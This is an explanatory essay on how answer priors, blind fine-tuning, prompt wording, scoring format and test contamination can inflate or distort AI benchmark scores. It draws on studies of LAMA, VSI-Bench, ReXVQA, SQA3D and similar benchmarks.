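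In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) followed a video model through training with a reward for correct answers. To test whether the model was using the video, Xu shuffled the frames and measured how often its answer stayed the same. This share was about 75–78% for the first 16 steps, then rose to about 91% within roughly a dozen more, with nearly identical timing in two runs. A penalty for unchanged answers worked much better when Xu introduced it before the rise than after. The sudden rise may have little to do with answer frequencies, because a model can also give the same answer after shuffling if it recognized an object in a single frame. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) reports another indirect sign, that rewarding only the final answer quickly made a model's responses shorter and less varied.

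### Prompts that learned the answers

The most detailed demonstration that training can teach a model an answer prior is older and uses facts instead of pictures. In 2019, researchers introduced LAMA, a benchmark meant to measure how many facts a language model had learned in pretraining. It turns each fact into a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counts the fact as known if the model's most probable word is correct. The facts belong to 41 relations, such as place of birth or native language, which serve as question types. LAMA had no training set because its designers wanted to test models without further training.

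The main model in these experiments was BERT, which Google released in 2018. It completed 31.1% of the facts correctly with the original handwritten sentences. Other researchers suspected that clumsy wording kept BERT from completing some facts it had learned, so they collected about a thousand facts per relation from Wikidata, an online database, and used them to search for better prompts. None of these facts was in LAMA, and learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born, so the search seemed harmless.

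Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that it did help, at least on average. The frequency baseline, which took its frequencies from the training facts, scored 17.3% on LAMA. In those facts, 60% of the native languages were French, and 72% of the places in the continent relation were in Antarctica. A naive Bayes classifier, which also uses simple statistics about the words in each name, scored 24.6%. Neither method used a language model. The classifier learned, for example, that an organization with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and so scored 59.6% on the "member of" relation, compared with 2.2% for the most frequent answer.

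Zhong and colleagues tested whether prompt searches exploit these patterns by applying their own search method, OptiPrompt, to a copy of BERT whose parameters were all random. OptiPrompt replaces the words of the prompt with lists of numbers and adjusts them to reduce the cross-entropy loss on the training facts. A random network contains no facts, so any correct answers must come from the training data. On a slightly reduced test set, OptiPrompt got 19.9% right, and nearly all of its correct answers were the most frequent ones for their relations. When the researchers fine-tuned the random network itself instead, it scored 19.8%.

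The main experiments tuned only the prompts, not BERT's weights. A five-part prompt has just 3,840 adjustable numbers, but that was enough for it to learn which answers were common. Fine-tuning can adjust far more, up to all 110 million of BERT's parameters.

The real BERT also gave the top answer too often. For the positions people have held, AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for actual words, produced a prompt made up of the person's name followed by "explorers voting municipal → consecrated". BERT completed it with "bishop" for every person in the test, although that was correct for only 27.3% of them. AutoPrompt had excluded prompts that contained proper nouns or the answers themselves to try to prevent this. Adding "a" to the end of the prompt "has the position of" also raised the share of "bishop" answers, from 9.5% to 50.9%.

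To separate learning from recall, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into "easy" and "hard" facts. A fact was easy if naive Bayes or either of two fine-tuned control networks got it right, and hard otherwise. One control network had entirely random parameters, and the other had random word representations. The table includes LPAQA, which chooses among prompts found by text mining and paraphrasing.

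| Facts | Handwritten | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

Accuracy was 34.1 points higher with OptiPrompt than with handwritten prompts on the easy facts, and 8.7 points higher on the hard ones. The difference between easy and hard facts was extreme for some relations, such as the positions that athletes play. There, AutoPrompt scored 100% on easy facts and 0% on hard ones, because its prompt almost always elicited "midfielder". Both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

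Frequency learning doesn't explain all of the improvement on easy facts, however. BERT may really know many of these facts, and the handwritten prompts had already elicited 41.5% of them without any training data. The improvement on hard facts may not be recall either, because the training data may contain patterns that none of the three controls detected. Zhong and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell which strategy produced a particular answer.

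Wording alone can also change the score greatly. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, wrote several prompts with the same meaning for each relation. When asked which languages people speak, a larger version of BERT scored between 3.90% and 65.44%, depending on the prompt. So the handwritten prompts probably did underestimate BERT's knowledge, as the researchers who searched for better prompts had suspected. But a higher score after the search could mean that the new prompt was clearer, that it favored the frequent answers, or both.

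### Splits that make the prior useless

One way to separate these explanations is to test only on answers that never appear in training. A model that has learned only the training frequencies would then score zero. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) used such "stratified" splits to study the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta.

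The prior in their study came from pretraining, not from a benchmark. When they asked Llama 3 to count a row of identical letters, it favored multiples of ten, which are common in ordinary text, and answered 11.5% of the questions correctly. On a simple cipher whose solution was "infidel", it worked out every letter correctly and then answered "infield". Adding the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge" raised its counting accuracy to 49.2%, so the model must have had some ability to count that it wasn't using.

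The researchers then tried probing, training a small extra network to read the answer from the model's internal activity. The probes did well when the training and test questions came from a random split. On a stratified split, their accuracy started at chance and fell to 0% during training. The good results on the random split were therefore poor evidence that Llama 3 had worked out the answers, because the probes may have memorized links between patterns and answers from the training questions.

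Fine-tuning gave much better results on stratified splits:

| Llama 3 8B | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Lightly fine-tuned, all layers | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Lightly fine-tuned, best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The frequencies of the training answers can't explain these gains, since none of those answers was correct in the test. Those frequencies made the gains harder to achieve, because cross-entropy lowers the score of any answer that never occurs in training. This may partly explain why adjusting all the layers worked less well for counting, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. After fine-tuning, the preference for multiples of ten was gone and the model made more mistakes on longer rows, as one would expect if it was counting.

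Fine-tuning can therefore weaken an old prior as well as teach a new one. However, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned only on stratified splits, while most benchmarks use random splits, which leave the answer prior intact.

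## Models trained without the evidence that still score well

Researchers have tested models without the videos, X-rays or 3D scans that the questions were about, and these "blind" models scored well each time. It is harder to tell what those scores imply about "sighted" models, which do have the evidence.

### Spatial questions about video

Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on the 10,000 questions they had generated from VSI-Bench's templates. These covered every VSI-Bench task except route planning, with at most 20 questions of each type from any one scene. They then tested the model on VSI-Bench with and without the video. The last column gives the sighted-blind gap, the score with the evidence minus the score without it.

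| LLaVA-Video-7B | With video | Without video | Sighted-blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Gain | 20.4 | 18.8 | 1.6 |

Fine-tuning raised the blind score almost as much as the sighted score. Learning the frequent answers probably accounts for some of the blind model's gain. VSI-Bench's frequency baselines average about 36 when weighted by the number of questions in each task. The blind model started ten points below that average, so it wasn't yet making good use of the common answers, and it finished almost nine points above. A model that had learned only the most frequent answer to each type of question would have stopped near 36, so this one probably also learned something else, such as the usual size of each kind of object.

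We can conclude that 18.8 of the 20.4 points had nothing to do with seeing only if the model answered those questions the same way when it had the video. A high blind score can also go with a larger gap between the scores with and without video. Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial reasoning, scored 66.1 with the video and 46.9 without it.

### Chest X-rays

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions about chest X-rays. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, without the images. The best of the eight models tested, MedGemma, scored 83.2%. On 200 randomly chosen cases it scored 83.8%, while the best of three radiology residents scored 77.3%. Pal and colleagues called this a milestone at which AI exceeded expert performance.

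Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, fine-tuned a text-only language model on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions with the X-rays removed. The model, Qwen2.5-3B, has 3 billion parameters and came out about nine months before the benchmark. On held-out test questions, it beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of what the missing X-rays showed, some indistinguishable from the reference explanations, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a model used the image.

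This result badly weakens the claim that a high ReXVQA score shows expert skill at reading X-rays. It doesn't show that the blind model knows more radiology than the doctors, who hadn't practiced on 100,000 questions in the same format. The human scores also come from only three trainees. The experiment can't show how much the X-rays would have added after the same training, because the model takes only text and couldn't be tested with them. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

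### Questions about 3D rooms

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the closer comparison in *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, using SQA3D, a benchmark in which each item includes a 3D scan of a room, a description of where someone is standing in it, and a question such as "What is on my right?" They took models that accept 3D scans and fine-tuned a second version of each on the questions and answers alone, a method called blind fine-tuning. Scores are the percentage of answers that match the reference, with some allowance for wording.

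On SQA3D, a model called LEO scored 52.2 with the scans and 50.6 when fine-tuned without them. Another model, Chat-Scene, scored 57.2 with the scans and 51.4 without them. On ScanQA, a similar benchmark, LEO scored slightly higher without the scans (33.0) than with them (32.3).

Ma and colleagues also removed the scans from the ordinary version of LEO at test time, without retraining it. Its score fell to 43.3, about seven points below that of the version fine-tuned without scans. Removing the evidence only at test time can therefore understate how much a model could learn from the text. When they shuffled the 3D input instead, LEO scored 46.7.

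Perhaps the most striking result is that LEO's score barely changed, from 52.2 to 51.7, when it had the scan but not the description of where the person was standing. Nobody can work out what is on a person's right without knowing which way the person is facing. Unless LEO could recover this from the 3D data, it must have answered many of these questions without working out any directions.

### A test without the guessable questions

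To build a harder benchmark, Ma and colleagues compared the sighted and blind versions of LEO, Chat-Scene and a model called 3D-LLM on SQA3D's 3,519 test questions. They removed a question if both versions of any one model answered it correctly, and also if GPT-4o-mini could answer it from the text. One of the discarded questions was "What instrument in front of you is ebony and ivory?", to which the answer is a piano. The 1,485 remaining questions became Real-3DQA. (VSI-Bench-Debiased, from Brown and colleagues, and B-Clean, from Asadi and colleagues, are other attempts to repair benchmarks by removing questions.)

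| Model | Used in the filter? | SQA3D | Real-3DQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LLM | Yes | 49.6 | 10.4 |
| LEO | Yes | 52.2 | 19.1 |
| Chat-Scene | Yes | 57.2 | 22.1 |
| Chat-3D v2 | No | 48.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT4Scene | No | 63.3 | 36.9 |

Ma and colleagues read these drops as evidence that the models struggle with spatial relationships once the easy clues are gone. But the filter would have lowered the scores even if the models had relied entirely on the scans. Suppose a model uses the scan to answer half of the questions correctly, and its blind version independently guesses half correctly. Both are right on a quarter of the questions. Removing that quarter takes away half of the sighted model's correct answers and lowers its score from 50% to 33%.

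The filter also widens the gap between the sighted and blind versions simply by leaving fewer questions. LEO beat its blind version by 1.6 points on SQA3D, or about 56 questions. Removing questions that both versions got right doesn't change that difference, but it is 3.8 points of the remaining 1,485 questions. The gap on Real-3DQA was 5.5 points (19.1 against 13.6), so more than half of the widening could come from having fewer questions.

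Chat-3D v2 and GPT4Scene provide a better test because the filter didn't use their answers. Chat-3D v2's score still fell by 38 points and GPT4Scene's by 26, so the drops don't come only from deleting each model's own successes. But GPT4Scene kept 58% of its original score, compared with 21% to 39% for the three models used in the filter. Chat-3D v2 kept only 20%, but it shares some developers with Chat-Scene and may get many of the same questions right.

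Even these two drops don't show that the models were ignoring the scans. Some questions, such as the color of a large bed, are easy for any model that uses the scan, and a filter based on correct answers removes many of those too. The published scores imply that GPT4Scene got about 83% of the removed questions right, compared with 37% of the others. The removed questions could have been guessable without the scans, or just easy with them. One check would be to remove questions that the sighted models got right and their blind versions got wrong. If GPT4Scene's score fell as much per question removed, easiness would be the better explanation.

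### Turning the viewer around

Ma and colleagues also tested whether models could keep track of a room when the person in it turned. They rewrote the description for turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, kept the question the same and updated the answer. This produced 750 sets of four questions. Their viewpoint-rotation score is the average of the percentages of sets in which a model gets at least one, at least two, at least three and all four questions right. GPT4Scene scored highest at 18.2%, the average of 55.5%, 14.3%, 2.5% and 0.5%.

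This score is identical to ordinary accuracy, although they describe it as stricter. A set with three correct answers counts toward three of the four percentages, so it contributes three quarters of a point, just as it would in an average over all 3,000 questions.

The separate percentages are more informative. A model that understood 18% of the rooms perfectly and failed on the rest would get all four questions right in 18% of the sets, but GPT4Scene did so in 0.5%. If its four answers were independent, each with an 18.2% chance of being right, it would get at least one right in about 55% of the sets, at least two in 15%, at least three in 2% and all four in 0.1%, which is close to its actual results. Getting one view right therefore seems to have made GPT4Scene little more likely to get the others right. A model that gave the same answer from every direction would show a similar weakness,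 because the correct answer usually changes as the person turns. These results are better evidence of poor spatial understanding than the drop on Real-3DQA, since most of the 3,000 questions are new and weren't selected by the filter.

### Training on what the blind model can't guess

Ma and colleagues then changed the training to make models rely more on the scans. Their method gives more weight to answers that the blind model finds surprising. Surprise is the cross-entropy loss on the correct answer, and the weight is

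weight = blind model's surprise / current model's surprise

The method calculates a weight for each word or part of a word in the answer. If the blind model gives the correct answer a probability of 5% and the current model gives it 50%, the weight is 3.00 / 0.69, or about 4.3. If the blind model gives it 90% instead, the weight is about 0.15, so the example hardly affects training.

| Model and training | SQA3D | Real-3DQA |
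|---|---|---|
| LEO, ordinary | 52.2 | 19.1 |
| LEO, blind | 50.6 | 13.6 |
| LEO, reweighted | 48.2 | 29.3 |
| Chat-Scene, ordinary | 57.2 | 22.1 |
| Chat-Scene, blind | 51.4 | 14.4 |
| Chat-Scene, reweighted | 48.9 | 33.9 |

On a version of ScanQA filtered in the same way, the reweighted training raised LEO's score from 6.1 to 13.9. In a sample of 100 questions, both models also gave more attention to the 3D data after this training, which is consistent with them using it more.

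Part of the gain on Real-3DQA may come from the filter, though, because it removed many questions that the ordinary versions got right. A new version that makes different mistakes will therefore tend to score higher than they do, even if it uses the scans no better. Retraining LEO the ordinary way from a different random start would show how large this effect is.

Scores on SQA3D fell after the reweighted training. Chat-Scene got 591 questions wrong that it had previously got right. The filter had removed 441 of these questions, and the blind version had answered 413 of the 591 correctly. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model mainly lost shortcuts and that its understanding of 3D had not weakened.

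However, most of Chat-Scene's correct answers were originally on the removed questions. Its scores imply about 1,685 correct answers there and 328 on Real-3DQA. After the reweighted training, it lost about a quarter of its correct answers on the removed questions but nearly half (150 of 328) on Real-3DQA, where shortcuts should have been least useful. It more than made up for the Real-3DQA losses by getting other questions there right. The training seems to have changed many of its answers, and the 591 reversals are weak evidence that it mostly lost shortcuts.

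### Solvable without the evidence, or solved without it

High blind scores suggest an argument about sighted models:

1. A blind model scores well, so the text and the answer patterns are enough to answer many of the questions.
2. A sighted model trained on the same questions has the same text and answers to learn from, so it can use these clues too.
3. It does use them, instead of the evidence, on the questions that the blind model gets right.
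4. Its score is therefore higher than its ability to use the evidence would earn.

The blind experiments show that the clues exist, and a sighted model could plausibly learn them, but the experiments don't show that it does. When a question mentions ebony and ivory, a blind model can name the piano from those words, but a sighted model may instead have recognized the piano in the scan.

When a model trained without the evidence can answer a question correctly, a correct answer from a model given the evidence is only a weak sign that it used that evidence. A high score without the evidence is therefore a good reason to distrust a benchmark, even if it doesn't prove that a particular model's score is inflated.

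Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether natural language inference models that can ignore context actually do so. These models decide whether one sentence, the premise, supports another sentence, contradicts it or does neither. On the SNLI dataset, a model that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, and one that saw both was right 91% of the time. The researchers chose examples from SNLI and a related dataset that simple or partial-input models got right, and rewrote the context in 600 of them so that the correct answer changed. For instance, they replaced a girl walking an ox in a green field with a girl riding one through the Sahara, which made "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true instead of false.

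A model that ignored the context would have kept its old answer and got all of these edited examples wrong. The models that saw the full input got about 74% right, so they usually used the context, even though they could have answered the original examples without it. But their accuracy was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into one where the premise supported the statement.

### Changing the evidence instead of removing it

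Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, argue that neither kind of blind test can show how a model trained with the evidence works. A model fine-tuned without the evidence may have learned to use clues that the original model ignores. Removing the evidence from the original model's input at test time keeps the model the same, but gives it a kind of input it may never have seen in training. Elazar and colleagues instead replace the evidence with evidence from another question and check whether the model's answer changes.

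The results varied by dataset. On three reading-comprehension datasets, blind models, which were trained without part of the input, scored far above the majority baseline, but the full-input models still changed their answers more than 95% of the time. On MNLI, another inference dataset, full-input models changed their answers between 47% and 82% of the time. A high blind score was therefore a poor guide to how much the full-input models relied on shortcuts. On the second version of the VQA benchmark, the BLIP model changed 65% of its answers when it received the wrong picture.

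One of their results suggests that even a few examples can teach a shortcut. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its MNLI answers after a swap. With three sets of examples, it changed only 62.0%, although its accuracy on the ordinary test improved.

When some answers are very common, a model may repeat its answer after the evidence is swapped even if it uses the evidence correctly. If "2" is correct for 55% of counting questions, as in the earlier example, about a third of randomly chosen pairs of rooms have the same correct answer, and a model that counted perfectly would repeat its answer on those swaps. The researcher needs to choose a room with a different count or subtract the repetitions expected from a perfect model.

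In a recent medical study, *ViCoR*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven versions of the multimodal model Qwen3-VL-4B on different selections of training data and tested them on 2,000 questions. One version used only the fifth of the data for which the image seemed to matter most to training. Its accuracy fell by 30.7 points when it received the wrong image, compared with at most 21.6 points for the others. The choice of training data can therefore affect how much a model depends on images.

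With a blank image, the same version lost 48.9 points. It averaged about 65% on the full benchmarks, so its accuracy with a blank image was probably below 20%. Random guessing usually does better than that on multiple-choice questions. The blank image seems to have disrupted the model as well as withholding information, the problem Elazar and colleagues describe.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, applied the same logic to models that can answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. They built a set of 820 questions in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options but different correct answers, so a model that ignores the question can do no better than chance. They ranked 12 language models on this set and on the original questions, and the two rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation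 (Kendall's τ) of about 0.9. The best models had therefore not reached the top mainly by exploiting the options. However, similar rankings don't rule out inflated scores, because the rankings would stay the same if every model gained ten points from the same shortcut.

### Comparing answers question by question

Two models with similar totals may get quite different questions right. The counts from the Real-3DQA filter imply that both versions of LEO were right on roughly 1,200 to 1,340 of SQA3D's questions. The sighted version had about 1,840 correct answers in all, so some 500 to 640 of them were on questions that the blind version missed. The blind version in turn got about 440 to 580 right that the sighted version missed. (These are estimates, since the filter and the published scores may not have used exactly the same scoring rule.)

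It would be wrong to credit the scans with all of the 500 to 640, because the blind version had nearly as many successes of its own without them. Two blind models trained from different random starts would also disagree on many questions. Researchers would need to train several sighted and several blind versions to find out how much disagreement is normal. The scans probably help on questions that nearly all the sighted versions get right and nearly all the blind versions miss.

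When a model trained with the scan and one trained without it both answer a question correctly, retraining cannot show whether the first model used the scan, the wording of the question or both. Finding out requires changing the evidence, such as replacing a piano in the scan with a guitar while leaving the question unchanged. If the model still answers "piano", it is relying on the wording.

### Frequent answers or richer clues

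None of the three blind experiments shows that the models relied mainly on how common each answer was, and there are signs that they used much more than that. SQA3D's answers had been balanced to make guessing harder, but LEO's blind version still scored 50.6. A model can guess "piano" from a question about an instrument of ebony and ivory, even if "piano" is rarely the correct answer. When LEO had no scan, removing the description of where the person stood lowered its score from 43.3 to 30.1. These descriptions often name nearby furniture, which may help a model guess what else is in the room.

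The wording of the X-ray questions may also contain clues. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and incorrect options and may have phrased them differently. Asadi and colleagues attribute their blind model's success to hidden clues in the text and to the structure of the benchmark, but they haven't identified which clues it used.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training several blind models on the same questions with different amounts of text. The first would receive only a label for the question type, such as "counting", so it could learn only how often each answer occurs for that type. The second would also receive the name of the object, the third would add the full question, and the fourth would add the answer options. The difference in score between each model and the next would show roughly how much the added text helped.

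Researchers could also check which questions a blind model gets right. A model that always gives the most frequent answer is right only when that answer is correct. Zhong and colleagues found that nearly all of their random network's successes were on such questions. If a blind model also gets many questions with rare answers right, it must be using other clues or knowledge. For the chest X-ray model, this check would require only its existing answers and a count of how often each finding is correct in the training questions.

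## What zero-shot testing shows and what it hides

A blind model can learn a benchmark's frequent answers because it trains on questions like those in the test. A model tested zero-shot has had no such training, so it shouldn't have learned that "2" is correct for half of the counting questions. If it scores well above chance, it probably used the evidence or its general knowledge.

Zero-shot scores can overstate a model's skill in two cases. The answers it tends to give may happen to be frequent in the benchmark, as with LongVILA-8B, which tended to answer "2" without any fine-tuning. Or its pretraining data may have included the benchmark or similar data. Zero-shot scores can also be too low, because a model may have the skill but not give its answer in the form that the scoring program expects.

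### Three reasons a score can rise

Fine-tuning can improve a model's answer format, its skill and its knowledge of the answer prior. All three raise the score, which is roughly

A = r × [s + (1 − s) × g]

where r is the share of answers that the scoring program can read, s is the share of questions the model can solve, and g is how often its guesses are right on the rest.

Suppose each question has five possible answers, and one of them is correct 52% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the model guesses evenly among the five, so 20% of its guesses are right. The table adds the three improvements one at a time.

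| | Readable (r) | Solved (s) | Correct guesses (g) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 80% | 30% | 20% | 35.2% |
| With better format | 100% | 30% | 20% | 44.0% |
| With more skill | 100% | 40% | 20% | 52.0% |
| With the answer prior | 100% | 40% | 52% | 71.2% |

The total gain is 36 points, with 8.8 from format, 8.0 from skill and 19.2 from the answer prior. The split between skill and prior depends on which the model learns first. If it learned the prior first, the prior would add 22.4 points and the skill only 4.8, because the model would already be guessing the right answer to many of the questions the skill lets it solve.

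Researchers can measure the effect of format by rescoring the model's saved outputs with a program that accepts an answer in any form. The outputs are the same, so any difference in the score comes from the scoring method.

To remove the effect of the prior, researchers can test both versions of the model on questions where all five answers are equally common, so any way of guessing is right 20% of the time. With format accounted for, the original model scores 44% and the fine-tuned model 52%, and the difference is due to skill. A shifted test deliberately makes the answer that was common in training rare. If that answer is correct only 10% of the time, the fine-tuned model scores 46%, just 2 points ahead of the original, although fine-tuning raised the share of questions it can solve from 30% to 40%.

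Blind fine-tuning measures the prior less exactly, because the model also learns the answer format. LLaVA-Video-7B gained 18.8 points on VSI-Bench after fine-tuning without the video, and some of that gain may have come from learning to reply with just a number or letter.

### Correct answers that the scorer misses

The format effect can be very large. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On a question about a runner's average speed, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model also chose B, but put the letter in a box. A scoring program that accepted only boxed answers marked only the trained model correct.

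By that program's scoring, training raised accuracy by 30.6 points on 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. When a program that also read answers in the text scored the same outputs, the gain was 9.8 points. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, switching to the second program reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain was due to format. When other language models scored a sample of the responses in place of Lyu's program, without knowing which model had written them, the share was 77%.

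Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt reduced the share only to 79%. However, two 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe showed almost no format effect. Lyu also pooled only comparisons with a clear reported gain, and the share falls to 75% if all gains and losses are counted. None of these models had trained on the benchmarks, so we can't use the results to estimate how much of an ordinary fine-tuning gain comes from format. They do show that a low zero-shot score is poor evidence of low skill until someone has read the model's answers.

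The format of the prompt also affects the score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, did much worse when they wrapped the questions in its official chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to the score it had achieved before training without the template.

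### Fine-tuned on one dataset, tested on another

If fine-tuning teaches a general skill, the gain should carry over to other datasets that require that skill. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, tested this on models that are now several generations old. They fine-tuned each model on one dataset of questions about images and tested it on four. The table gives the scores of ALBEF, the stronger of their two main models.

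| Fine-tuned on | VQA v2 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.1 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 19.8 |
| GQA | 50.3 | 64.2 | 22.8 | 12.5 |
| Visual Genome | 33.4 | 23.6 | 44.6 | 12.3 |
| VizWiz | 34.4 | 22.8 | 9.1 | 47.1 |

ALBEF always did best on the dataset it had trained on. The smallest drop was about 5 points, when it was trained on VQA v2 and tested on Visual Genome, and many drops were above 20. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues concluded that the models had largely learned to solve particular benchmarks rather than the general task.

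Some of the errors seem to come from answer priors learned in training. The ViLBERT model, fine-tuned on VQA v2, often answered "2" to Visual Genome questions whose answer was "1". After training on Visual Genome, it sometimes answered "helmet" when asked what a skateboarder was wearing for protection, even though the skateboarder wasn't wearing one.

But much else changes between datasets. Visually impaired people took the VizWiz photographs and asked the questions, and many of the pictures are blurred or don't show the object. About 28% of the questions are unanswerable, so a program that always replied "unanswerable" would score roughly 28%, well above the scores of the ALBEF versions trained on other datasets. Knowing when to give that reply depends partly on a useful skill, partly on a convention of the dataset and partly on an answer prior, and the scores don't show how much each contributes.

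The researchers checked whether the models did worse on other datasets because they had never seen the right answers in training. When the researchers counted only questions whose answers were common in both VQA v2 and GQA, ALBEF still lost 14.1 points on GQA, the same as before. They also checked whether the scoring was too strict, since it rejected "on table" when the reference answer was "table". Human raters accepted many more answers, raising scores by up to 33.5 points. On most datasets, scores rose more for models trained elsewhere than for models trained on that dataset, but a gap remained.

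They also found that the answers that contributed most to a drop in accuracy tended to be rarer in the other dataset's training questions, with rank correlations for ALBEF between 0.13 and 0.55. This is weaker evidence for the prior than it seems, because they multiplied each answer's drop by its number of test questions. Common answers would therefore show larger drops even if accuracy fell equally for all answers. Those answers are also common in the matching training set, which by itself creates some correlation.

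VQA-CP is a closer test because it rearranges the VQA questions so that the frequent answers differ between training and test, while the images and the style of question stay the same. ALBEF scored 49.6 on VQA-CP and 72.1 on the ordinary split.

### A shortcut that appeared with training

None of those comparisons includes a zero-shot score. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) tested the language model RoBERTa-large before and after fine-tuning, on both ordinary questions and questions designed to defeat a shortcut.

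The shortcut was word overlap. On inference datasets such as MNLI, one sentence usually follows from another if it repeats the same words. A model that relies on this will wrongly decide that "The scientist resigned" follows from "The managers near the scientist resigned". To test the model zero-shot, the researchers put a blank between the two sentences and compared the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no". They then fine-tuned it on 512 examples of each label. (Scores are accuracy, except for the question pairs, where they are F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.)

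| Training data | Ordinary test, before and after | Challenge test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 → 84.3 | 62.6 → 54.8 |
| SNLI | 49.7 → 88.1 | 64.7 → 50.1 |
| Quora question pairs | 35.4 → 82.1 | 51.8 → 29.6 |

Fine-tuning raised every ordinary score and lowered every challenge score. The 54.8 average on HANS, the challenge test for MNLI, hides two opposite changes. On sentence pairs with the simplest kind of overlap, accuracy reached 100% where the shortcut gives the right answer and fell below 10% where it doesn't.

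The zero-shot model scored 62.6% on HANS, modestly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing between its two labels. Training made the model worse at something it could already partly do, but the ordinary test alone would not have revealed this. Adding examples mattered more than making extra passes over the same ones, which suggests that the model learned the shortcut from regularities in the data.

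When Utama and colleagues penalized the model for moving far from its original parameters, it scored 82.7 on MNLI and 60.2 on HANS. Its MNLI score was only 1.6 points lower than without the penalty, and it recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS during fine-tuning. The model could therefore make most of its gain on MNLI without relying so heavily on word overlap.

The experiment shows that fine-tuning can make a model rely on a shortcut much more than it did zero-shot. But word overlap isn't an answer prior, since a model has to read both sentences to use it, so the result might not apply to answer priors.

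### Priors that come from pretraining and prompts

A model that has never seen a benchmark is still biased toward some answers. Llama 3's bias toward multiples of ten, which lowered its counting score, was one example. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace et al., 2021) found similar biases in GPT-3. On DBPedia, a test of sorting texts into 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist" in zero-shot testing. It tended to choose topics more often if their names were more common in ordinary text.

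These habits usually lower a zero-shot score because they rarely match the benchmark's answers. Fine-tuning that replaces them with the benchmark's own prior can therefore raise the score in two ways. It removes the harmful habits, which isn't a shortcut, and it teaches the model to favor the benchmark's frequent answers, which is a shortcut.

Worked examples in the prompt introduce further biases. Zhao and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters four solved examples from LAMA, the test of factual knowledge. The model repeated one of the four example answers in 50.2% of its answers, although one of them was correct for only 24.7% of the questions. Even 24.7% is high for a test of facts, and it means that a model could get about a quarter of the questions right by choosing well among the four answers in its prompt.

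The order of the examples matters too. On film reviews, rearranging the same four examples could change accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%, and the model was more likely to give answers that appeared near the end of the prompt. Few-shot scores may therefore depend as much on the examples as on the model.

The researchers measured these preferences by replacing the review with "N/A". A model with no preference would give "positive" a probability of 50%, but GPT-3, when shown one pair of examples, gave it 61.8%. They corrected for this by dividing the probability of each answer by its probability for "N/A". If a real review gets 60% positive and 40% negative, the results are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the corrected answer is "negative". This raised accuracy by up to 30 points without further training, so the uncorrected scores had understated what the model could do.

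The correction assumes that a model given no information should assign equal probability to every answer. That suits a balanced set of reviews. On a benchmark where "2" is correct half of the time, the same correction could lower the score of a model that favors "2", but make that score a better measure of the model's ability to count.

### When zero-shot models have seen the benchmark

The strongest reason to doubt a zero-shot score is that the model may have trained on the test. Outsiders usually can't check. In a position paper, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that the developers of most language models don't report how much their training and test data overlap, and nobody else has the training data needed to calculate it.

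Indirect tests can still reveal some memorization. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, had evidently memorized much of MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems. When Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was newer than the models, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

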